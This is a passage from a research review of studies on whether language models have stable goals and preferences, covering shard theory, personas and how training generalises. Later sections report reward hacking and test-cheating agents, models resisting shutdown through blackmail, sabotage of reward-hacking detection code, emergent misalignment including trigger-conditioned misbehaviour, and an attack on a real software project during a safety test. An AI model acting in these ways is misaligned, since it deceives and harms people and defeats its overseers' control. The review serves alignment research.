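An agent can also do well while its internal picture of the world appears poor. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model much weaker than current leading models, on navigating grids described in text. On 11 by 11 grids, 84.1 percent of its moves were optimal. But a probe trained to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations identified only about three quarters of the squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal roughly where they were but missed many walls.

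This doesn't prove that the model's representation of the grid is incoherent. The probe used activations at only a few positions in the text, and the model may not need a complete copy of the grid there because it can still access the one in its prompt. But on average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the one the probe reconstructed. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid.

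*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent needs an accurate world model to be good at a wide enough range of tasks. The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The agent's input includes a goal, which may be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

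Under these conditions, an observer can work out the probability *P* that an action in one state leads to another state, just from how the agent responds to different goals. The estimate differs from the true probability by at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method gives the agent goals it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways and observes which it chooses. As a simplified example, suppose a door opens on 30 percent of attempts. Before trying it 50 times, the agent must bet on whether it will open at most *k* times or more than *k* times. A good agent bets on more than 10 if *k* is 10, and on at most 20 if *k* is 20. It switches when *k* is about 15, and dividing that by the 50 attempts gives the door's 30 percent chance of opening.

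The bound tightens as the agent handles longer goals. For a transition with a probability of one half, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent with goals of up to 51 subgoals, or for an agent with goals of up to 101 subgoals that succeeds at half the best possible rate. In a small simulated environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But if an agent optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action, its choices give no information about these probabilities.

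The theorem applies to any policy that performs well enough, even an enormous table of stored actions that never predicts anything, so it doesn't show that capable agents plan. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains the model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

It also doesn't show whether the agent has a constant goal of its own, because the observer supplies the goal and changes it from one test to the next. An agent with a single utility function and an agent with many shards could have the same accurate world model.

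### Testing what ranks the plans

To distinguish these two agents, researchers would have to keep the planner and world model fixed, vary the context, and check whether the ranking of plans changes. This wasn't possible in the Sokoban and chess studies because each agent had only one task.

Researchers could train an agent to push boxes onto red or blue targets, with the same reward for either color. During training, red targets would mostly appear in bright rooms and blue ones in dark rooms. In the test, both colors would appear in both kinds of room. Shard theory predicts that the agent will lean toward red in bright rooms and blue in dark ones. If the agent instead had a fixed utility function over outcomes, its preference between the colors should not depend on the room's brightness.

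Several checks would be necessary before counting such a change as a change of objective:

- With only one target present, the agent should solve levels equally well in both kinds of room. Otherwise the light may be affecting its skill.
- When a wall blocks the chosen route, the agent should find another route to the same target. A bag of heuristics might fail here.
- Probes should show that the agent expects the same pushes to have the same effects in both rooms, so that a difference in beliefs can't explain the choice.

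The test should also vary the lengths of the routes. The agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied takes whichever route connects first, so if bright light only made paths to red targets grow faster, the agent would choose red more often when the routes were about equally long. If it walked ten extra steps to reach red in a bright room and ten extra steps to reach blue in a dark one, a change in how it ranks plans would be more plausible. Researchers could then copy the activations that mark the targets from a bright room into a dark one. If the agent preferred red in the dark room but its routes still fit that room's walls, those activations would be good candidates for the part that ranks plans.

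Both sides would have to agree beforehand whether a utility function may refer to the light, as they would for the mouse that chose between cheese and water.

Arghal and colleagues ran an experiment fairly close to this test. They placed a key in some grids that had no door, where it was useless, and the prompt explained what keys and doors do. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67.3 percent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt.

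A model that detours for a key it doesn't need may have learned to pursue keys even when they are useless, or it may mistakenly expect this one to be useful. To tell these apart, an experimenter could ask the model what the key does in that grid and keep only the runs in which it answers correctly. The experimenter could then present the same grid once as a video game and once as a warehouse floor plan. If the model solved both equally well but detoured for the key only in the game, the context would be changing what it pursues.

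## Whether language models' preferences stay the same across contexts

The useless key distracted one model in one kind of grid. Researchers can test language models more broadly by having them choose between the same two outcomes in many settings. A model with a single utility function over outcomes should make the same choice in every setting, apart from random errors.

### Fitting utilities to paired choices

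In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which every outcome *x* has an average utility μ_x. The utility varies at random from one comparison to the next, with standard deviation σ_x. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

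P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50 percent and 1 into 84 percent. Suppose a cure for a disease has an average utility of 1 and a parrot has 0. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model chooses the cure 92 percent of the time. If both are 1, it does so 76 percent of the time.

The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. The value that larger models gave a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as language models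 get larger. Some of these values are disturbing, such as GPT-4o's fitted utilities, which imply that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The model's good fit to held-out choices is much better evidence for the rational-agent model than a utility function invented to fit a spinning robot. The Thurstonian model uses 1,000 numbers, two for each of 500 outcomes, to predict choices among 124,750 pairs, so it could easily have predicted the held-out choices badly. But the choices all came from the same kind of bare question, so the good fit doesn't show that the utilities would be the same in another setting.

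### Random noise and dependence on context

The Thurstonian model treats all inconsistency as noise. Suppose two models choose between *X* and *Y* many times, half the time while writing a news article and half the time while writing a social media post:

| Model | Chooses *X* in the article | Chooses *X* in the post | Chooses *X* overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 90% | 10% | 50% |

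Pooling the choices across settings makes both models look indifferent. Predictions that ignore the setting have an average log probability of −0.69 for both models. Taking the setting into account doesn't improve the predictions for the first model, but it raises the average to −0.33 for the second. Only the second model's inconsistency supports the idea of context-activated fragments.

Mazeika and colleagues found that translating or rephrasing the questions made little difference, but such changes don't alter the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task by having models make each choice while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or while answering the question on its own. The models could reason briefly before choosing. The study covers over 1.2 million choices by five models: two sizes of Llama,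 Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, including which has "better vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. Trhlik and colleagues compared every pair of settings for each model and trait, and found a statistically significant difference in 37 percent of the 300 comparisons. To see how much of this might be noise, they varied the wording of the question and the sampling temperature (how randomly a model picks its words) for the larger Llama model.

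| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

A test at the usual threshold gives a false positive about 5 percent of the time, so the temperature result is what one would expect if temperature had no effect. The changes between tasks also went in the same direction in all five models, which wouldn't happen if they were noise. Each model favored countries of the Global South more than usual in video blog scripts, and countries of the Global North more than usual in answers to the bare question.

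In the second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues used models' choices among 50 outcomes to fit separate utilities for each of five settings. The broad order hardly changed. The average rank correlation between settings was 0.96, and no setting made nuclear war attractive. But on average, 61 percent of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The ratios between outcomes' utilities also changed. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of that difference is sampling error, because noisy estimates differ even when the true ratio is the same, and ratios become unstable when a utility is close to zero.

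Still, some of the changes are hard to dismiss. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for none of the regions when writing a news article or a Reddit post, or when answering the question on its own. Of the five models, Claude was the most sensitive to context and the smaller Llama the least, so consistency across contexts doesn't seem to improve with capability.

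The results clearly show that the model's choices depend systematically on context, but they don't show that its own values changed. A writer with fixed opinions might make different choices in a Reddit post and a school essay because the two have different readers and conventions. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model infers the user wants. As with the mouse that chose between cheese and water, a single utility function can fit all the choices if it can take context into account.

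### Better versions of the same outcome

A model's preferences can also be inconsistent within a single context. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from least to most desirable. For religious freedom, for example, the versions might range from permission to worship only at home to permission to worship anywhere. If a model prefers the fourth version to some unrelated outcome, it should also prefer the fifth version to that outcome.

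They tested 100 such ladders against 30 unrelated outcomes, with 16 model configurations. A comparison passed if the model's rate of choosing the ladder's outcome never fell from one step to the next. On average, only 59.5 percent passed, and the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1 percent. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time, so they understood the order.

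Coherence didn't rise steadily with size. The small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 passed 25, 54 and 41 percent of comparisons without reasoning, and 58, 74 and 59 percent with it.

The test is strict, since a single small dip counts as a failure. The choice rates mostly rose along the ladders, and a smooth rising curve fitted them well. Ajayi and colleagues argue that random noise can't explain the failures because they were concentrated in certain topics. With reasoning, the models passed 89 percent of comparisons about lives and species but only 39 percent of those about personal freedom. Noise could still explain this difference, though, because the steps of the ladders may be closer in value for personal freedom, and even a little noise will often reverse the order of steps that are close.

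A better argument is that the models nearly always strongly favored one option in each comparison. A model might firmly choose an outcome over its rival and then just as firmly reject a better version of that outcome. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that each comparison may trigger its own response to the wording. That would be closer to a bag of heuristics than to shards, because nothing the model values has changed between the two questions.

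### Whether the preferences motivate anything

A utility function should also guide an agent's behavior when nobody is asking it to choose. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the paired choices with seven models and fitted utilities that predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would supposedly fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

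Other language models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcome. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries won 76.8 percent of the time when the prompt urged the model to try hard, so the models could have done better. Entries that would fund something harmful won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no promised outcome, so consequences had some effect on the models' writing.

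One explanation is that the fitted utilities describe how models answer a certain kind of question rather than their goals. Another is that the models didn't believe the sponsor was real, but then they would have had little reason to write worse entries for harmful causes. Training models not to help with harmful requests may have produced a specific reaction to harmful causes.

Two other studies found that the preferences researchers measure depend on how they elicit them. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models showed more concern for others when asked about their preferences than when they played strategic games. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) fitted utilities to models' choices with uncertain outcomes, and these utilities described the models' later actions much better than their stated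 preferences did.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model's preferences belong to a character it simulates, rather than to the model itself. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, it has to represent what each wants, and so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines one of these, which they call the Assistant. Users who talk to Claude or ChatGPT are mostly talking to this character.

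This view is another alternative to shard theory. It predicts that a model's preferences will stay fairly stable while it speaks as the Assistant, but will differ when the context calls up another character. Context would then select whole personalities, each about as coherent as a character in a story.

There is some evidence that the Assistant has a special status inside the network compared with other roles. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that the Assistant has a distinct place in the network's internal representations. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical account, argues that dedicated mechanisms support some personas, including the Assistant.

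The Assistant's preferences also appear in text the model writes as the user. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that offered one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails, and stopped just before the result. Heads led to a probability puzzle, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails led to a program for poisoning a city's water. When the model continued the message, it wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. In many variants of this test, it favored the result that led to the preferred task, while the same model before its later training gave the two results about equal probability.

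*ANIMASK* (2026) reports a similar result in role-play. Characters in simulated stories could state their personas accurately in interviews but often made the same decision as the model without a persona. The persona and the model's default differed at only about a quarter of the decision points. But when a persona called for crossing a moral line, the character usually crossed it.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant explains, and they describe a range of possibilities. On the "operating system" view, the network only simulates characters, and any goals belong to those characters. On the "shoggoth" view, named after an alien creature, the network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. The coin experiment fits both views, because its result could mean either that the network shares the Assistant's preferences or that the Assistant's traits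 leak into other text.

A "router" view lies between these and matters most for the question of fragments. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to use Bob for questions about those Olympics and Alice for everything else. The system would then hide what it knows, even though neither character lies. A researcher who understood Alice perfectly would fail to predict this, because it depends on the rule that selects which character answers.

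Marks and colleagues think that much larger amounts of later training could make the model less useful, by giving networks more opportunity to learn goals that don't belong to any character. They didn't notice this during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but that is their impression and they offer no measurement.

### One preference signal or several

A network that can play characters with opposite tastes might store each character's preferences separately or use one signal for all of them. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a shared signal in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had the models choose between pairs of tasks, fitted utilities to the choices, and trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility from the network's activations. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the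 utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

The researchers had trained the probe only on the Assistant's choices. To test whether it worked for other personas, they prompted the models to adopt six, including a mathematician, a strategist and an evil character. The evil persona is the most informative because its utilities correlated negatively with the Assistant's (−0.146). If the probe had learned only the Assistant's preferences, its predictions should have correlated negatively with the evil persona's choices. Instead, the correlation was +0.243 when the probe read the activations of a model playing that persona.

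A correlation of 0.243 is weak, but for every pair among the seven personas, a probe trained on one predicted the other's preferences better than the similarity of their preferences would explain. In Gemma, the probe also scored answers to harmful requests lower than answers to harmless ones when the Assistant was speaking, and higher when the evil persona was speaking. A similar probe trained on another network's representation of the same text didn't show this reversal, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain it.

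Editing the activations gave stronger results. Gilg and colleagues added the probe's pattern to the activations on one task's text and subtracted it from those on the other's. In Gemma, the Assistant's probability of choosing a task was about 1 percent when the pattern was subtracted from that task and about 99 percent when it was added. Across the other personas, the average moved from about 5 to 95 percent. The edits could even make the evil persona choose helpful tasks, which suggests that the pattern doesn't just represent obedience to the persona's instructions.

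So the personas seem to share part of a signal for how good an option is, while the persona determines which options get a high value. The sharing is incomplete, because each probe was biased toward the persona it came from. It may also depend on how the persona arises. In Qwen, a probe trained on the Assistant was essentially useless for reading a sadistic persona that further training had put in the weights, and vice versa. The edits didn't work in Qwen either.

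It was unclear whether the maze network had separate parts for the cheese and the corner or one part that compared them. Gilg and colleagues' results suggest that Gemma, at least, has a shared component for comparing options. This is compatible with shard theory, since its shards all bid to one planner. A single utility function with the persona as an input would also produce a shared signal.

### A language model with a goal in its prompt

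Paired choices test what a model prefers when nobody has given it a goal. Arghal and colleagues tested how steadily GPT-OSS-20B pursues an assigned goal, using the same grids in which a useless key distracted it. They mirrored and rotated the grids, and swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, so its behavior doesn't depend on a habit such as heading for the top right.

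When a locked door made the key necessary, the model reached the goal every time and 98.7 percent of its moves were optimal, so it can treat a key as a means to an end. In grids with a door removed, it still reached the goal 98.9 percent of the time, despite its detours for useless keys.

Before the model reasoned about its next move, probes could find more information in its activations about the grid's layout and about plans several moves long. Afterwards, the activations were mostly about the next move. Someone who probed only at the end might conclude that the model doesn't look ahead.

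The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. This alone doesn't show that its goal changed, because these grids are also harder to solve. Checking whether the mistakes lead in a consistent direction would help show whether the goal changed.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows program, separate these two kinds of error. They have a model attempt the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

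error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error.

Suppose a yes-or-no question gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the error is the squared distance from 1. Three models attempt it ten times each:

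| Correct answers | Error | Consistent part (bias²) | Inconsistent part (variance) | Inconsistent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 1 | 1² = 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 9 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The first model might have the wrong goal or just a false belief. Inconsistency accounts for the largest share of the third model's error, but that model is the best of the three and less erratic than the second. A rising share means that inconsistency accounts for more of the remaining error, not necessarily that the model is becoming more erratic.

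Hägele and colleagues applied this to science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. These models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones. The inconsistent share grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder tasks require more reasoning, so this might only reflect difficulty. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each science question by whether they used more or less reasoning than usual. The longer attempts still had a larger inconsistent share, although both groups were about equally accurate. But letting models reason for longer in general slightly reduced the share in most models, and averaging several answers reduced it more.

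Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors of both kinds. The inconsistent share of errors fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate each step of an optimizer as it approached the lowest point of a simple function. Larger networks reduced their consistent error much faster than their inconsistent error, as if they learned the objective sooner than how to pursue it steadily.

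Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That seems reasonable for tasks like these, which have a correct answer that training rewarded. The researchers expect consistent errors to dominate where the training objective itself is wrong, as it was for the mouse that learned to go to the corner.

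An agent with one goal and unreliable execution would also make inconsistent errors, so such errors aren't evidence for shards. But some of what the study counts as inconsistency may be systematic. On the science and general-knowledge questions, the study used different examples in the prompt for each attempt. If certain examples reliably led the model to a certain wrong answer, the study would count this as variance, as in the table of two models that both chose *X* half the time. Repeating the attempts with fixed examples would show how much of the variance depends on context.

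### What the accounts can claim

The consistency of language models' paired choices is a strong result for supporters of the rational-agent model. But if the fitted utilities are a language model's goals, they should stay the same across tasks and affect how hard it works, and mostly they don't. Supporters could answer that the real goal is to do what the user wants, which would explain why the language model makes different choices for a Reddit post than for a school essay. But then the fitted utilities aren't the goal, and their consistency is no longer evidence that the language model has one.

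The persona selection model can explain both results, because the Assistant character has steady opinions and a language model may take on a different character in a video blog. The explanation would be testable only if it specified beforehand which character a setting elicits and what that character prefers. These studies provide little support for subagent models, because none of them gave two personas a joint decision in which they could bargain or block each other.

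Shard theory predicted that preferences would depend on context, but a shard must also come from past reinforcement. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that the dependence they found comes from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from many kinds of authors and receives no reward. If so, the models contain context-activated fragments that aren't shards. Researchers could check this by giving a model the same choices before and after reinforcement learning. If its preferences already differed between contexts before reinforcement learning, reinforcement didn't create those differences.

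A second experiment could separate the model's preferences from the voice of the text it is writing. The model would write a Reddit post or a school essay and then, in the same conversation, choose which of two charities should receive a real donation. It would be told clearly that the writing task has no bearing on the choice. If the choice still depended on the kind of text, the conventions of Reddit could no longer explain it.

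## How far trained behavior carries over to new contexts

Researchers can also study what training does to a model by training it in one kind of situation and checking where else its behavior changes. The changes should stay near the training situations if training builds influences that depend on context, but should spread if it shapes one underlying goal or character.

### Misbehavior that spreads

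Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found the best-known example of narrow training changing a model's behavior in unrelated contexts, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 answers to coding requests, all containing code with undisclosed security flaws. When the researchers then asked the model eight questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned. Some praised Nazi leaders or said that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

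In a control experiment, the model learned to write the same flawed code, but for users who had asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security. This model didn't misbehave more broadly, so the flawed code alone can't explain the spread. The spread seems to have depended on what the code implied about its author, which fits the persona selection model.

A rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the network starts with odds of 1 to 99 that an answer's author is malicious, and malicious authors are ten times as likely as honest ones to hide a flaw in an answer. Three flawed answers multiply the odds by 1,000, raising the probability that the author is malicious to about 91 percent. Such an author would probably also give bad answers about ruling the world. If the user had requested the flaws, honest and malicious authors would both have supplied them, so the odds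 would have stayed at 1 to 99. Training may have a similar effect, though it doesn't literally calculate these odds.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write flawed code only when the request contained a certain marker. On the unrelated questions, this model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the marker and less than 0.1 percent of the time without it. A trained influence can therefore affect behavior across many topics and still depend on a single cue.

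Training a model to reward hack, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading, can also affect its behavior in other contexts. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as padding a text with the keywords a grader counts. After this training, GPT-4.1 also gave users dangerous advice and tried to avoid shutdown.

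These models learned by imitating examples, whereas MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement, which is closer to what shard theory describes. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where the cheats earned reward. Once it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved elsewhere too. For example, when they asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Safety training on ordinary chats made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools to act on its own. When the training prompts described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but its other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent.

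In an interview with Qureshi, Owain Evans, who worked on the study of flawed code, discusses a "dial" inside models that controls how evil they are. If narrow training turns a dial shared across topics, misbehavior should also appear on unrelated topics. But the experiment with the marker shows that a cue in the prompt can determine whether the same broad misbehavior appears, so a model with a shared dial need not have one fixed character.

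### Training on actions and on reasons

Developers would like good behavior to spread as easily. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid shutdown. In their tests, a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They compared several kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 and measured the amount of text in tokens (words or pieces of words).

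| Extra training | Tokens | Misaligned behavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More scenarios with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last kind of training looked least like the tests. The users faced the dilemmas, and the AI only gave advice, without tools or a goal of its own to protect. This training needed far less text to achieve the same result, and it also produced the best overall score on a separate automated audit covering many other situations. Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misalignment on such audits.

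The training that produced the drop from 22 to 15 percent had little effect even in situations very similar to those it covered, so the drop isn't really an example of confinement. Better evidence of confinement is that training on scenarios similar to the tests could nearly eliminate misbehavior in them without improving audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't receive it. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence.

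The advantage of the advice also depended on its quality. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step where Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), misaligned behavior rose from about 1 to 19 percent. They think the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning along with the right answers. That is plausible, but the advice and the scenarios differ in both content and context, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

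Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much less often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. Kutasov and colleagues infer that, in situations its safety training hadn't covered, the model fell back on what it had learned from stories about AIs. They therefore trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Later reinforcement learning didn't undo the improvement. But the models still answered differently when asked what Claude believed than when asked what they themselves believed.

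Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that documents describing values can determine what a model learns from later training. They gave two models documents describing different values, then fine-tuned both identically, and the models generalized to different values. The fine-tuning alone would not have been enough to predict the difference. This agrees with shard theory's claim that values depend on the training path, although learning from documents is not reinforcement.

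### When good examples have little effect

OpenAI had less success with training on documents. Its March 2026 paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used a model about the size of o4-mini. One version of the model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well, another trained on the same number about AIs that choose to misbehave, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar tasks, with no safety training.

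On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the version with good examples chose the aligned answer most often and the one with bad examples least often. The difference shrank on questions taken from a textbook. In more realistic chats, the two versions mostly scored about the same, and on a benchmark about concern for people's well-being, the version with bad examples did better. In agentic tasks, the average scores of all three versions were indistinguishable.

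This looks like what context-bound influences would produce, but training on either kind of document improved scores on some chat tests, compared with skipping the stage. OpenAI suggests that both kinds made the model attend more to alignment. If so, the documents had a broad effect, though not the intended one.

The result doesn't contradict Kutasov and colleagues' finding, because the documents, models and later training all differed. But it shows that stories about good AIs are not enough by themselves.

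Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues report more encouraging results in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5 percent of an ordinary mix of reinforcement learning tasks with tasks that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, and the model improved on 44 of 53 alignment benchmarks outside the training data. When they rewarded these traits only in conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations on other subjects. Both results come from reward rather than imitation, and they are good evidence that reinforcement in one area can affect many others.

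In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training against ten failures, such as deception, one at a time. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in audits with longer conversations. For each failure, the agents optimized for several benchmarks at once, which may have prevented fixes that worked only in one kind of test.

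In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team at Anthropic investigates misbehavior, so it probably sees failures more often than successes. Still, the judgment is a useful check on average benchmark scores, which can improve while serious problems remain in particular situations.

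### A teammate's cheat

Context can also change a model's behavior without any further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests had a wrong expected answer, so a correct program would fail it. Vaid told them not to write code to get around the test and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone.

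Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which labeled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Agents' cheating carried over to new problems only under some conditions. When agents went on to a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding figures were 39 and 32 percent. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labeled accepted, cheating on the first problem reached 30 percent when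 honest agents posted no warnings, but all 3,055 agents that attempted the second problem followed the rule.

The weights never changed in these experiments, so seeing a cheat must have activated tendencies the model already had rather than created a new shard. When both problems were in the same conversation, the first was still in the agent's context when it started the second, so the carryover may not have required a lasting change in what the agent valued. The much smaller effect on fresh agents supports this.

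It is harder to say which tendency the cheat activated. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, or it may just show them how to pass. Vaid tested this by keeping the code the same and changing the record about it. When the record included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat's author, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. Permission therefore matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because most agents still copied a cheat that the team had rejected.

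Vaid also looked for a sign of permission in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. On a scale where 0 means working alone and 1 means being told that cheating is allowed, the activations scored 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after the same cheat without labels. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence of such a sign.

A single goal could explain part of the pattern. An agent whose goal is to do whatever the people in charge will accept might follow the written rule until it sees them accept a violation. But that agent should stop copying the cheat once the record shows it was rejected, and most of these agents kept copying it.

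### What models say and what they do

If a model's judgments and actions came from one stable ranking of outcomes, one might expect them to agree. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of that situation. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make attacks less frequent (AISI, 2026).

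Shard theory can explain this gap, since a direct question about harm may activate influences that are inactive during a long technical task. But an agent can believe "this would harm real people" without caring much, so a single utility function that gives a lot of weight to finishing the task and little to harm would produce the same gap. The model's beliefs may also have differed between the two situations, because during the attacks it often reasoned that the people were simulated, on grounds that Järviniemi and colleagues call invalid.

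Researchers could narrow this down by asking the question mid-task and then letting the model continue. If the model said that the attack would harm real people and then stopped attacking, its concern about harm had probably been inactive before the question. If it kept attacking, the concern was probably weak or poorly connected to the parts that determined its actions.

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The online discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* asks whether this imperfect view of how models reason should lead us to reassess the theory. One reply says that shard theory describes current language models fairly well, since they aren't maximizers and don't treat reward as their goal, but that more capable models may become more coherent and more interested in reward. The questioner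 had expected a goal-directed shard to take control eventually, then noticed that the theory itself predicts this. It is unclear whether shard theory is meant to remain true after that happens. Nobody in the discussion analyzes an actual chain of thought.

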